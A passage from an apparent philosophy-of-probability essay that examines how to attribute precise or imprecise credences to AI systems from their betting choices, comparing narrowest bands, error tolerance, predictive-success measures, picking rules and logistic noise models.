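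If the interpreter reads the hundred refusals as unanimous, no set fits, because every member must be at most 0.70 and the purchase at 0.95 requires a member of at least 0.95. A single slip can therefore widen the band to cover most of the scale or leave the system without a representor.

Echenique and colleagues face the same difficulty, because their smallest e has to cover a person's most extreme choice. They recalculated it after dropping the one or two most damaging of each person's 25 choices, and also tried averaging the adjustments instead of taking the largest. Their main findings, such as that younger people came closer to expected utility than older people, held up under both methods. A defender of narrow bands can likewise report how the band changes without the choice that widens it most. If dropping that choice shrinks the band from 0.4–0.95 to 0.4–0.6, the interpreter should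 repeat the offer at 0.95 before attributing anything that depends on that choice.

### Precise after two offers, vacuous after a thousand

If every choice has to fit, the narrowest band can widen but never narrow as choices accumulate. A new purchase may raise the top, and a new refusal may lower the bottom. The narrowest band always has zero width after one offer, so a system may look precise simply because nobody has tested it much.

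Suppose a system has a band from 0.3 to 0.7 and is equally likely to buy or refuse at any price inside it. If we make one offer at each of two prices inside the band, its choices will fit a precise credence three times out of four, since they conflict only if it refuses at the lower price and buys at the higher one. The chance falls to about 31 per cent with four prices and about 1 per cent with ten.

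Making many offers creates the opposite problem if the system makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it has a precise credence of 0.5 but takes the wrong option 1 per cent of the time, whatever the price. If we make 100 offers at each of our ten prices, there is about a 75 per cent chance that the narrowest band will stretch at least from 0.15 to 0.85. As we make more offers, the band keeps spreading towards the ends of the price range, even though the credence is precise.

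The smallest e also depends on the prices offered. Echenique and colleagues analysed an experiment in which roughly 1,100 participants all faced the same 25 budgets. For 172 of them, the smallest e was the same, 3.5925, because the same budget required the largest adjustment.

The best reply is to treat the narrowest band as a lower bound on the real one. A system that follows a permissive rule and makes no mistakes never buys above the top of its real band and never refuses a price below the bottom, so the narrowest adequate band can't be wider than the real one. With enough offers, it will come close to the real band if the system sometimes takes each permitted option. Interpreters can also compare systems fairly by giving them the same offers the same number of times. But neither reply works well for a system that makes mistakes, because the narrowest band is then no longer a lower bound.

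### Allowing some choices not to fit

An interpreter can allow for mistakes by requiring the set to permit at least a stated share of the choices, say 95 per cent, instead of all of them. The band can then shrink again as choices accumulate. A stray purchase at 0.95 is 10 per cent of ten choices, so the set has to cover it, but it is only 1 per cent of a hundred, so the interpreter can leave it out.

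But the share of misfits the interpreter tolerates may determine whether the system has an imprecise credence at all. Suppose we offer the ticket ten times at each of the ten prices. The system always buys below 0.40 and always refuses above 0.60, but at both 0.45 and 0.55 it buys five times and refuses five times. If every choice has to fit, the narrowest band runs from 0.45 to 0.55. But a precise credence of 0.45 fits all the choices at 0.45, because buying and refusing tie at that price, and the only misfits are the five purchases at 0.55, out of 100 choices. So the system has an imprecise credence if the interpreter tolerates 4 per cent of misfits, but doesn't need one if she tolerates 5 per cent.

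Once the interpreter treats some choices as mistakes, she also has to explain why the purchase at 0.60 or the refusal at 0.40 wasn't one. Echenique and colleagues point out that a general enough model of errors would make expected utility theory untestable, so they specified the sources of error in advance. Even so, their conclusions varied with how much error they allowed. In one test on a Dutch sample, the share of people whose choices they could call inconsistent with expected utility ranged from 5 to 30 per cent, depending on how they assumed people misperceive prices.

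The defender's best answer is to estimate the error rate separately, from offers where credences make no difference. If a system turns down one free ticket in a hundred, a tolerance of 1 per cent has some independent support. But mistakes are probably more common when two options are close in value, as they are at prices inside the band. A rate estimated from easy choices would then be too low for hard ones, and the remaining mistakes would still look like imprecision. The interpreter therefore has to test whether the band or a precise credence with random error better predicts new choices. This test can penalise wide bands automatically.

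### Trading imprecision for strange utilities

All of this assumes that utility is linear in money. An interpreter who may change the utilities can remove the imprecision altogether. A system that has a precise credence of 0.5 and wants to lose money would buy the ticket at 0.60, where it expects to lose 10 cents, and refuse it at 0.40, where it would expect to gain 10 cents. The narrowest band for this system has zero width. An even simpler approach is to suppose that the system values doing exactly what it does. If the option it takes always has a utility of 1 and every other option has a utility of 0, any precise credence fits any pattern of choices.

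*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows how hard it is to rule out such attributions by appealing to simplicity. The paper models a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which contains all of the person's biases. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which is a complete rule for how to act. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward function is. More observation wouldn't help, since the paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy.

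The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination, and consider three degenerate cases:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward function that rewards following the observed policy
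- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward function that penalises following the observed policy

A programmer who had the policy could build any of these with a little extra code. Any other combination that fits the behaviour also generates the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate combinations are therefore about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and the complexity comparable. So simplicity can't reliably distinguish someone who pursues a goal well from someone who wants the opposite but acts against what they want. These results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

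They conjecture, but don't prove, that the combination we would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. In support, they point to the detail of human biases, the variation in people's judgements about rationality, and the failure of past attempts to find a simple method. These arguments leave open the possibility that a sensible account of someone's goals and biases is very complicated and still the shortest way to generate their behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. The result about reversing signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

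Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) extends the conclusion to beliefs, which an observer can't separate from preferences and biases by looking at the policy alone. He doesn't think this justifies general scepticism, because observers can add what he calls normative assumptions, such as that a particular pattern of choices is a bias. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough for an algorithm to learn the rest from other sources. In his pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them.

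*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) proposes that an observer who knew both a person's planner and their behaviour could deduce what the person wants.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more cautious in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Several reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour, even with a fixed model of how goals lead to behaviour. For the most common models, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which reward functions fit. They also note that any simple model of human behaviour will be partly wrong.

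Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't refute the policy of attributing the narrowest band, because a narrow band isn't the same as a short program. The policy gives a definite answer for our tickets once the interpreter has fixed the utilities and the decision rule. The result shows that she can't fix them with a general preference for simplicity. The defender can take the utilities from the payoffs in the prompt and check them with other offers. For example, a system that wanted to lose money would turn down a free dollar.

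This check works only if the utilities stay the same across choices. Echenique and colleagues prove that, for the budget choices they study, letting utilities vary within a given limit fits exactly the same data as letting beliefs vary within that limit. In our ticket example, a precise credence of 0.5 fits both choices if, at the first offer, money counts 1.5 times as much when R is true as when R is false, and at the second offer, two thirds as much. Those weights differ by a factor of 2.25, just as the odds did.

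Their data also show how misleading the belief version can be. The experimenters told participants that two accounts had equal chances of paying out, yet the smallest e for the median person in the Dutch sample was about 2.7. An e of that size means treating a 50 per cent chance as if it were about 79 per cent in at least one choice. It is more plausible that people made mistakes than that half of them had such credences about a chance they knew.

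### Walley's opposite policy

Peter Walley's *natural extension* instead gives the least committal set that respects a person's assessments, such as the prices at which she is willing to buy or sell a ticket. This set contains every credence compatible with those assessments. If it runs from 0.30 to 0.45, the smallest-set policy could attribute a single credence of 0.35. Before she has made any assessments, natural extension gives the vacuous representor, while the smallest-set policy gives a precise credence.

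The smallest-set policy treats missing information as precision, a weakness that Walley's approach reveals. But Walley's approach can't explain away inconsistent choices, because they leave the compatible set empty.

The defender can reply that natural extension has a different purpose, which is to work out what follows from the assessments a person has made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Walley thought that most models capture only some of a person's dispositions to bet. A function may therefore remain in the set only because nobody has made the offer that would exclude it. An interpreter who took the whole set to be the system's state of belief would have to assign a vacuous representor to every untested system.

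The two policies are more useful together. If a system's repeated choices require a band that covers 0.40 to 0.60 and stays within 0.30 to 0.70, the interpreter can report that the width is between 0.20 and 0.40, then make offers at 0.35 and 0.65 to narrow that range.

### Width that follows the evidence

Joyce's view that credences should be no sharper than the evidence requires leads to a different objection. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, illustrates his view with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce holds that if you know nothing else about the coin, your representor must include a function for every value in that range. If you had a precise credence of 0.5, you would be acting as if you had reason to rule out the other chances.

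Suppose a system with only this evidence buys a ticket on heads at 0.40 and refuses one at 0.60. Under the smallest-set policy, we attribute a precise credence to the system, which Joyce thinks no rational agent would have. This is a serious problem for interpretationists, who are supposed to attribute beliefs that make the system rational.

Evidence can also widen a band. In an example from Lyon, an urn holds 30 black balls and 70 that are red or blue, so your band for blue runs from 0 to 0.7. A friend tells you that between 30 and 60 balls are blue, so your band narrows to between 0.3 and 0.6. Then someone you trust more convinces you that your friend was lying, and the band widens to roughly where it began. An interpreter who pooled all your choices would miss these changes, because the narrowest band that fits the whole record can't shrink as choices are added. She has to fit a separate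 band for each state of the evidence.

The defender can question whether rationality requires the wide band. Lyon assumes that imprecise evidence calls for imprecise credences, but says he knows of no arguments for or against this principle. Schoenfield argues that the requirement can't come from the pursuit of accuracy. Suppose we score the accuracy of every state of belief from 0 to 1. If the coin lands heads, the score of a precise credence in heads goes continuously from 0 to 1 as the credence does, so some precise credence has the same score as the imprecise state. The two must also score equally if the coin lands tails. Otherwise one would be more accurate in one case and no less accurate in the other, which Schoenfield thinks should never happen between states made up of probability functions. So some precise credence is exactly as accurate as the imprecise state however the coin lands.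 This is awkward for Joyce, who thinks that rules of evidence exist to serve accuracy, but someone who thinks evidence matters in its own right can reject the argument's starting point.

A more practical reply is that a system may not respond to its evidence as it should. If the interpreter read the width of the band from the evidence alone, she could never discover that a system was overconfident about the coin with the unknown chance. She can instead form an expectation from the evidence and test it against the system's choices, by making the same offers about that coin and a fair one. If the narrowest bands that fit its choices were equally wide for both coins, the evidence would not explain their width.

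## Measuring whether a set of credences predicts anything

The narrowest adequate band is a definite attribution, but finding it doesn't show whether it fits because it is right or because it permits nearly everything. Economists face the same difficulty when they test whether shoppers maximise utility. Beatty and Crawford (2011) observe in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* that when the data pass the test, it is hard to know whether the result supports the theory or only shows that "almost anything goes". They recommend a measure from Reinhard Selten, which discounts a theory's success by how much behaviour the theory allows.

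### Hit rate minus area

Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, considers theories that predict only that the outcome will fall within some set of possible outcomes. He calls these area theories. The hit rate r is the share of observations that fall in the set, the area a is the share of all possible outcomes that the set contains, and predictive success is

m = r − a.

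A theory that permits every outcome has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores 0. A theory whose set of permitted outcomes was chosen at random would also score 0 on average.

A representor with a permissive rule is an area theory, meaning that it predicts a set of possible outcomes. We count one run through our ten tickets, priced from 0.05 to 0.95, as one observation. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 allows 4 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choices, so its area is about 0.004. Its score is the share of runs that fit minus this area, which is 0.996 if every run fits. The vacuous representor allows every pattern, so it scores 0 whatever the system does.

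The discount can be large on real data. *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) tested four models on the purchases of 671 Spanish households. The model in which each household maximises the same utility function in every period scored 0.012, which was not reliably different from zero. Demuynck's figures imply that about 92 per cent of the households passed this test, but that about 90 per cent of randomly generated purchases would also have passed. Only the model in which smokers build up a stock of addiction scored reliably above zero, at 0.15.

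One could divide the hit rate by the area instead of subtracting. In Demuynck's data, this ratio was highest for a model of lifetime planning that, judging by the figures, fitted exactly one household. Selten objects that the theory that maximizes the ratio predicts only the single most probable outcome, whereas the theory that maximizes r − a predicts every outcome that is more probable than average.

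The result also depends on whether we score whole runs or separate choices. Suppose a system always buys below 0.40, always refuses above 0.60, and tosses a fair coin at 0.45 and 0.55. If we score whole runs, a precise credence of 0.5 permits one pattern and fits a quarter of the runs, so it scores 0.249, far below the band's 0.996. If we score each choice separately, the precise credence fits 90 per cent of the choices and permits 10 of the 20 options, so it scores 0.4. The band also scores 0.4, because it fits all the choices but permits 12 of the 20 options. If the system bought at 0.45 even slightly more than half the time, the precise credence would score higher than the band.

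Whole runs seem the better unit because the question is whether one credal state fits all of a system's choices together. But the test is then harsh, since a run of ten choices counts as a miss if it contains a single slip.

### Counting near misses

In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure a model's flexibility by how closely it can fit data, even when the fit isn't exact. They draw random data sets from those they consider conceivable, fit the model to each one, and divide its error by the error of a simple benchmark that the model includes as a special case. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. It is 0 if the model can fit any conceivable data, and near 1 if the model rarely does much better than the benchmark. They also measure completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the benchmark that the model achieves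 on real data.

Their main example is cumulative prospect theory, a popular model of risky choice in which people distort probabilities. A version with three adjustable parameters was 95 per cent complete at predicting the average cash values people put on 25 lotteries. But its restrictiveness was only 0.29, so it would have captured about 71 per cent of the possible improvement even on random data. Without the parameter for how people value money, the model was still 91 per cent complete and its restrictiveness rose to 0.49.

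We can apply the same idea to the ten tickets. Let the error be the number of choices in a run that an attribution fails to fit, let the benchmark be a precise credence of 0.5, and generate runs by tossing a fair coin for every ticket. The benchmark then misses 5 choices on average. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 commits itself on eight tickets and misses 4, so its restrictiveness is 4/5, or 0.8. (This divides one average by the other, as in the newer version of the measure that Cueva (2026) describes in *Theory as Data Compression*.)

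The table also includes the claim that some precise credence fits, which lets the interpreter choose a different credence for each run. Selten's score is for the system that tosses a coin at 0.45 and 0.55.

| Attribution | Patterns allowed | Share of runs fitted | Selten's score | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 1 |
| Some precise credence | 11 | 0.75 | 0.739 | 0.58 |
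| Band from 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| Vacuous representor | 1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by area, the band and "some precise credence" both look extremely strict, since each allows about 1 per cent of the patterns or less. The restrictiveness measure does distinguish them. An interpreter who can choose the precise credence after each run fails to match only 2.9 choices on average, even when the system chooses by coin toss.

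To use either measure, we must decide which behaviour is conceivable. If we counted only runs in which the system never refuses a ticket and then buys a more expensive one, 11 patterns would remain. The band would allow 3 of them, and its area would rise from 0.004 to 0.27. That restriction would be a mistake here, because it excludes the inconsistent choices that imprecise credences are supposed to explain. Fudenberg and colleagues leave the decision to the analyst's judgement and recommend trying more than one set of conceivable behaviours. In their lottery example, dropping the requirement that people value better lotteries more highly raised the restrictiveness of prospect theory only from 0.29 to 0.35.

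### Fitting on one run and scoring on the next

None of these scores means much if the interpreter chooses the band and scores it on the same choices. Suppose a system decides on each ticket by tossing a fair coin, and the interpreter attributes to it the narrowest band that permits its choices in one run. The band always fits that run, and its area is about 0.44 on average, so the average score is about 0.56 even though the choices reflect no credences. On a second run, the band fits only 44 per cent of the time, and the average score falls to exactly zero.

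The interpreter can avoid this by fixing the band in advance or by fitting it to some choices and scoring it on others. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) thinks that fresh data solve only part of the problem, because the parameters still come from a closely related sample. People who hold a theory usually have views about which parameter values are plausible. Einsiedler treats these views as part of the theory, and proposes drawing parameters at random from earlier estimates to see how well they predict.

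With parameters drawn this way, prospect theory achieved 66 per cent of the completeness of its fitted version. Disappointment aversion, another model of risky choice, achieved only 3 per cent of the completeness of its fitted version. The equations of the three theories that Einsiedler tested excluded little conceivable behaviour by themselves, and most of the exclusion came from the views about plausible parameters.

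Representors are an extreme case, because all the content comes from committing to particular bands. An interpreter could choose those bands based on the system's choices about similar propositions, or use bands that predicted well for similar systems.

### The missing picking rule

Selten's score treats all permitted patterns alike and all misses alike. Statisticians usually prefer to compare hypotheses by their likelihoods, where a hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of what happened if that hypothesis is true. To calculate a likelihood for a representor, we need a picking rule, which is an assumption about how often the system takes each permitted option.

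Suppose the system tosses a fair coin whenever its representor leaves a choice open. Each of the 4 patterns permitted by the band from 0.4 to 0.6 then has a probability of 1/4, while each of the 1,024 patterns permitted by the vacuous representor has a probability of 1/1,024. If the system produces a pattern that both allow, the evidence favours the band by 256 to 1, and after two such runs by 65,536 to 1. Comparing likelihoods therefore automatically penalises a wide representor, which spreads its probability over more patterns.

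But the 1/4 and the 1/1,024 both depend on the fair coin, an extra assumption about the system that doesn't follow from the representor and its permissive rule. This is a serious problem for defenders of imprecise credences. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 and a precise credence of 0.5 lead to the same predictions for eight of the ten tickets. For the other two, at 0.45 and 0.55, the representor permits either choice, so without a picking rule the band makes no prediction that could be wrong.

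An interpreter could do without a picking rule by using Selten's measure. Hey's *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success* classes it among the measures for deterministic theories. But she would then be ignoring frequencies. If a system bought at 0.45 in 99 runs out of 100, the band would score the same as if the system had bought in 50, although the 99-run record looks much more like a precise credence with an occasional slip.

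The even split has the advantage of leaving nothing to adjust, but it depends on how the interpreter lists the options. If "refuse and explain why" is added to a prompt that offers "buy" and "refuse", an even split over permitted options lowers the chance of buying from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing relevant to R has changed.

Cueva's method gives an interpreter a reason to use the even split without believing that the system tosses coins. It takes the highest probability that any version of the theory assigns to each outcome, then scales these probabilities down so that they add up to 1. If each of the four permitted patterns is certain under some version of our band theory, all four start at 1 and end up equal. Each gets about 1/5 instead of 1/4, because Cueva reserves some probability for outcomes the theory rules out. This weighting minimises the interpreter's maximum loss from not knowing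 the system's habits in advance.

Another rule is that the system draws a credence at random from its band each time and acts on it. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and every value equally likely, it would buy at 0.45 three times out of four and at 0.55 one time out of four. This seems more realistic than a coin toss, since the system becomes less likely to buy as the price rises. But such a system is very hard to tell apart from one whose single credence fluctuates, so a defender of imprecise credences who adopts this rule gives up much of what they wanted to establish.

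The interpreter might instead estimate the frequencies from the system's choices. This works if she estimates one or two numbers and tests them on new choices. But if the picking rule can vary freely from ticket to ticket, some rule gives the observed pattern a probability of 1 even under the vacuous representor, and the triviality problem returns. Smolin and Wilder similarly warn that a single precise credence can encode any behaviour if the link from belief to action is flexible enough. They therefore require the probability of an action to change steadily in one direction as the credence rises.

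It is probably best to start with the even split, choose any alternative rule before seeing the test data, and treat the set of credences and the picking rule as one hypothesis. If the set predicts well only with a rule tailored to one system, the predictive success comes from the rule.

### Does an attribution have to predict?

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) supports the demand for predictive gain. Dennett holds that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, and that beliefs are such patterns in behaviour. Recording a run through the ten tickets takes 10 bits, one for each choice. Someone who knows that the band from 0.4 to 0.6 fits needs only 2 bits, for the choices at 0.45 and 0.55. Stating the band takes about 6 more bits, because there are 66 bands that ten tickets can tell apart, but the interpreter has to state it only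 once, however many runs follow. The vacuous representor saves no bits, so by Dennett's criterion it doesn't pick out a pattern.

Cueva turns this idea into a score, the proportion by which a theory shortens the description of the data. A band that fits every run scores 0.77, slightly less than the 0.8 expected from saving 8 bits out of 10, because Cueva reserves some probability for misses. This test is stricter than Selten's. A band that fitted only a fifth of the runs would have a predictive success of 0.196, but using it to describe the data would take about 3 per cent more space than listing them. Cueva found a real case in a prisoner's dilemma experiment, where the best area theory had positive predictive success but did not shorten the description.

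An interpreter who says a system has imprecise credences is making a psychological claim, so the measures in this section apply to it. Carr distinguishes the psychological claim that people's credences are in fact imprecise from the normative view that imprecise probability is a theory of what it is rational to believe. Someone who holds only the normative view can ignore these measures, because a theory of rationality doesn't have to predict anything. But that view doesn't imply that any particular system has imprecise credences. If a system ought to have a band from 0.2 to 0.8 given its evidence, the interpreter has at most a reason to test that band first.

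The psychological claim also needs more support than it usually gets. Carr reports the argument that, for creatures like us, there is typically no real difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001. That may well be true, but it supports only extremely narrow bands, which can't explain why a system buys at 0.60 and refuses at 0.40. Carr adds that there is no orthodox answer to how imprecise credences show up in behaviour or how they function differently from precise ones. Until defenders supply one, it is hard to see what they would be claiming about a system if they attributed imprecise credences to it but predicted nothing from them.

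Another objection appeals to charity, the principle associated with Donald Davidson that an interpreter should make sense of a subject as far as possible. A set of credences can make every choice permissible, whereas a precise credence with errors implies that some choices are mistakes. A charitable interpreter might therefore prefer the set even if it predicts slightly worse.

Preferring the more charitable interpretation is reasonable when it predicts almost as well. Suppose that over 100 new choices, a precise credence with errors gives each actual choice a probability of 0.80, and a representor with a picking rule gives each 0.79. The evidence favours the precise credence by only about 3.5 to 1, so someone who cares about charity could still prefer the representor. If the representor gave each choice a probability of 0.50, the ratio would be more than 10²⁰ to 1. Charity also can't be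 the only standard, because we would then always choose the vacuous representor, which makes almost any choice permissible. Goldstein and Lederman's definition of belief already combines the two standards by requiring rationality and good predictions.

Representationalists also object that behaviour isn't the only evidence. If researchers found that a network stored a lower and an upper value for R and used both when it chose, they would have good reason to attribute a band to it, even if a precise credence fitted its choices on ten tickets equally well. An interpretationist who cares only about behaviour would have to disagree, but the two sides can agree on a useful test. If researchers read 0.4 and 0.6 from a network's internal states without looking at its choices, they could score the band's predictions without any risk of having fitted it to those choices. They could also alter the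 stored values and check whether the prices at which the system wavers move accordingly. A band that passed these tests would have much better support than one inferred from choices alone.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the same standard to the more basic question of whether it is useful to describe a system as having goals at all. It compares device descriptions, which specify how the system responds to each input, with agent descriptions, which specify a goal and suppose that the system pursues it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead, is far easier to describe as trying to win than as a long list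 of numerical weights.

Orseau and colleagues' test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, though it may change its goal on rare occasions. The device hypothesis is that its move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it, which still leaves about 10¹⁴ possible devices, not counting those that sometimes deviate from their rule. Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to update on the triangle's path. Some paths favour the agent hypothesis and others favour the device hypothesis.

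Orseau and colleagues also need a picking rule, because several moves may be equally good ways to reach a balloon. They split the probability evenly among the best moves and allow for mistakes by averaging over every possible error rate. They also show that the choice of complexity penalty can decide the result. Under one such penalty, almost everything could look like an agent, because device descriptions would be penalised too heavily, and they suggest penalising agents more heavily to compensate.

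Comparing imprecise credences with devices is a useful safeguard. Suppose the model discussed earlier, whose developer trained it to turn down anything that looks like gambling, refuses ten offers in a row. The device description "refuse every offer" gives this a probability of 1, while the vacuous representor with a fair coin gives it 1/1,024. An interpreter who compared the vacuous representor only with precise credences might not notice that a description without any credences predicts far better.

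Their treatment of mistakes also shows that the earlier ratio of 256 to 1 depends heavily on a perfect fit. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 predicts a definite choice on eight of the ten tickets. If we average over every possible error rate for those eight and keep the fair coin for the other two, a run with no misfits favours the band over the vacuous representor by only 28 to 1. One misfit reduces the ratio to about 3.6 to 1, and two leave the band with almost no advantage.

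## Noise around a single credence

An interpreter who allows for occasional mistakes may not need a band at all. A system that buys the ticket on R at 0.60 and refuses it at 0.40 could have a single credence of 0.5 and have made two mistakes. On this noise reading, the system has one precise credence, and its choices scatter around the ones that fit that credence.

### The logistic rule

Mistakes are probably rarer when they cost more, and the logistic rule builds this in. If the system's credence is x and the price is q, buying is worth x − q, and the rule says

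probability of buying = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − q))).

When the price equals the credence, the system is equally likely to buy or refuse, and it becomes more likely to buy as the price falls. The number k measures how sensitive the system is to the difference between the price and the credence. If k is very large, the system almost never makes a mistake, and if k is 0, it buys each ticket with probability 1/2, whatever the price.

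With a credence of 0.5 and k = 11, the system buys at 0.60 and refuses at 0.40 about a quarter of the time each, so it makes both choices about 6 per cent of the time. A system with a band from 0.4 to 0.6 that tosses a fair coin at both prices makes both choices 25 per cent of the time. Observing both choices therefore favours the band by about 4 to 1, which is weak evidence, especially if the interpreter chose the band to fit them.

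In language models, part of the logistic rule holds by design. A model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this procedure is mathematically the same as the logistic model economists use for human choices. If a model must answer with a single token, the log odds of "buy" over "refuse" equal the difference between their scores divided by the temperature. The logistic rule also assumes that this difference is proportional to x − q, which the procedure does not guarantee and which may be false.

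### Noise can also fit anything

The logistic rule never gives a choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so every finite pattern of purchases and refusals has some chance of occurring. It therefore rules out even less than the vacuous representor, which does rule out paying 1.10 for the ticket. With a credence of 0.5 and k = 11, the logistic rule gives that purchase a chance of about 1 in 740. If a hypothesis counts as fitting any choices it doesn't rule out, the triviality charge applies to noise as well.

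The noise reading does better if we look at how probable it makes each pattern. With the same credence and k, the chance that the system refuses the five cheapest of our ten tickets and buys the five most expensive is less than one in a trillion. But as k approaches 0, the chance of every pattern approaches 1/1,024, the same as under the vacuous representor with a fair coin. If k can also be negative and vary from price to price, the interpreter can match almost any frequencies she observes.

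An extreme example shows why Smolin and Wilder warn against leaving the link between belief and action unrestricted. Suppose that a system's answer to each question depends on the matching binary digit of its credence, so that the seventh answer depends on the seventh digit. Every possible list of answers then fits some credence, even though that credence carries no information about how likely the event is. Smolin and Wilder require the chance of acting to rise with the credence. Under that rule, a system that made no mistakes could produce at most 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of 13 yes-or-no decisions, because its answers would switch from no to yes in a fixed order as the credence rose.

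Conclusions about human preferences can depend heavily on assumptions about noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that compare people's choices between a safe and a risky lottery with the values they put on each. Suppose each person has a stable preference and is more likely than not to express it under either method. If noise and preferences can otherwise vary freely from person to person, the percentage who choose the safe lottery and the percentage who value it more highly can take most possible combinations of values. Many researchers had concluded from the first percentage being higher that preferences are unstable.

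Even under their strongest assumptions about noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues could statistically reject stable preferences in only 20 per cent of 323 earlier experiments and 12 per cent of a second collection of 424. The second collection also recorded both the choices and the valuations of the same people. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used this information and assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed, they rejected stability in roughly 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. Interpreters of AI systems should therefore specify the noise in advance and collect data that link one answer to another.

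### A slope or a plateau

An interpreter can try to tell noise from a band by checking how often the system buys at each price. Suppose we make 20 offers at each of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70, each in a separate conversation. If the system has a credence of 0.5 and k = 11, we should expect about 18, 13, 7 and 2 purchases. If it has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and tosses a fair coin inside it, we should expect 20, 10, 10 and 0. With noise, purchases fall gradually as the price rises, whereas with a band they stay level inside it and change suddenly at each end.

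If the system buys 20, 10, 10 and 0 times, the evidence favours the band by about 300 to 1. With k at about 15, which suits these data better, the ratio is still about 110 to 1. These ratios assume that the interpreter didn't adjust the ends of the band to fit the data.

Purchases of 18, 13, 7 and 2 would refute the band outright, since it rules out refusing at 0.30. But it is fairer to allow for mistakes outside the band as well. If the system makes them 10 per cent of the time, the evidence favours the noise reading by only about 6 to 1. The two readings then make almost the same predictions at 0.30 and 0.70, and the 13 purchases at 0.45 could easily be chance, since a fair coin lands heads at least 13 times in 20 about 13 per cent of the time. With 100 offers at each price and the same proportions of purchases, the ratio would be more than 8,000 to 1.

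The interpreter could also choose more informative prices, just inside and just outside the suspected band. As the price rises from 0.38 to 0.42, the noise reading predicts that purchases will fall from about 79 to 71 per cent, while the band predicts a fall from 90 to 50 per cent, even with the mistakes.

### Noise that looks like a band

A plateau doesn't prove that the system has an imprecise credence, because other kinds of noise can produce one. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.5 but can tell which option is better only when their expected values differ by more than 10 cents. When the difference is 10 cents or less, it picks each option half the time. It will buy 20, 10, 10 and 0 times on average, as the band predicts.

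Raising the stakes may distinguish a system that has a single credence but can't detect small differences in value from one with imprecise credences. Suppose a ticket pays 10 dollars and costs 4.50. At a credence of 0.5, the expected gain is 50 cents, so a system with a 10-cent detection threshold should always buy. A system with a credence band from 0.4 to 0.6 could still refuse, because at 0.4 the ticket is worth only 4 dollars. If the threshold grows with the stakes, the interpreter can use bets on a fair coin instead, since a system that can't detect small differences should waver over those too.

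A system that acts on a credence of 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half would also produce the plateau. At any price between those two values, it buys when it acts on 0.6 and refuses when it acts on 0.4. Whether this is noise or two separate states of belief depends on what makes the system switch.

A preference for whichever option comes first can have a similar effect. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on menus of investments and found that moving an option could change the value a model attached to it. They note that this kind of instability is only observable when a model finds the options about equally good. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.5 and k = 50, and putting an option first adds 5 to the log odds of choosing it. If the interpreter shuffles the order, the system will buy about 20, 11, 9 and 0 times. Separating the answers by order would reveal the preference, because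 at 0.45 the system would almost always buy when "buy" came first, but only about 8 per cent of the time when it came second.

| Hypothesis | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.5, logistic noise with k = 11 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Band from 0.4 to 0.6, fair coin inside it | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Credence of 0.5, fair coin when values differ by 10 cents or less | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
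| Credence that switches between 0.4 and 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Credence of 0.5, k = 50, preference for the first option | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Band from 0.4 to 0.6, credence drawn at random from it each time | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

A band also produces a slope under the picking rule in the last row, so the four prices can only test a reading together with its picking rule or its kind of noise.

For single-token answers, the interpreter can make the difference clearer by halving the temperature, which squares the odds. The logistic system in the first row would then buy about 15 times at 0.45 and 5 times at 0.55, while a system with tied scores would still buy 10 times at each. If the model reasons before it answers, the effect of temperature is harder to predict, because the reasoning varies too.

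### Predicting sixteen answers from one credence

Smolin and Wilder tested the noise reading on nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in all three of their domains. Each model gave 16 answers about each case: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

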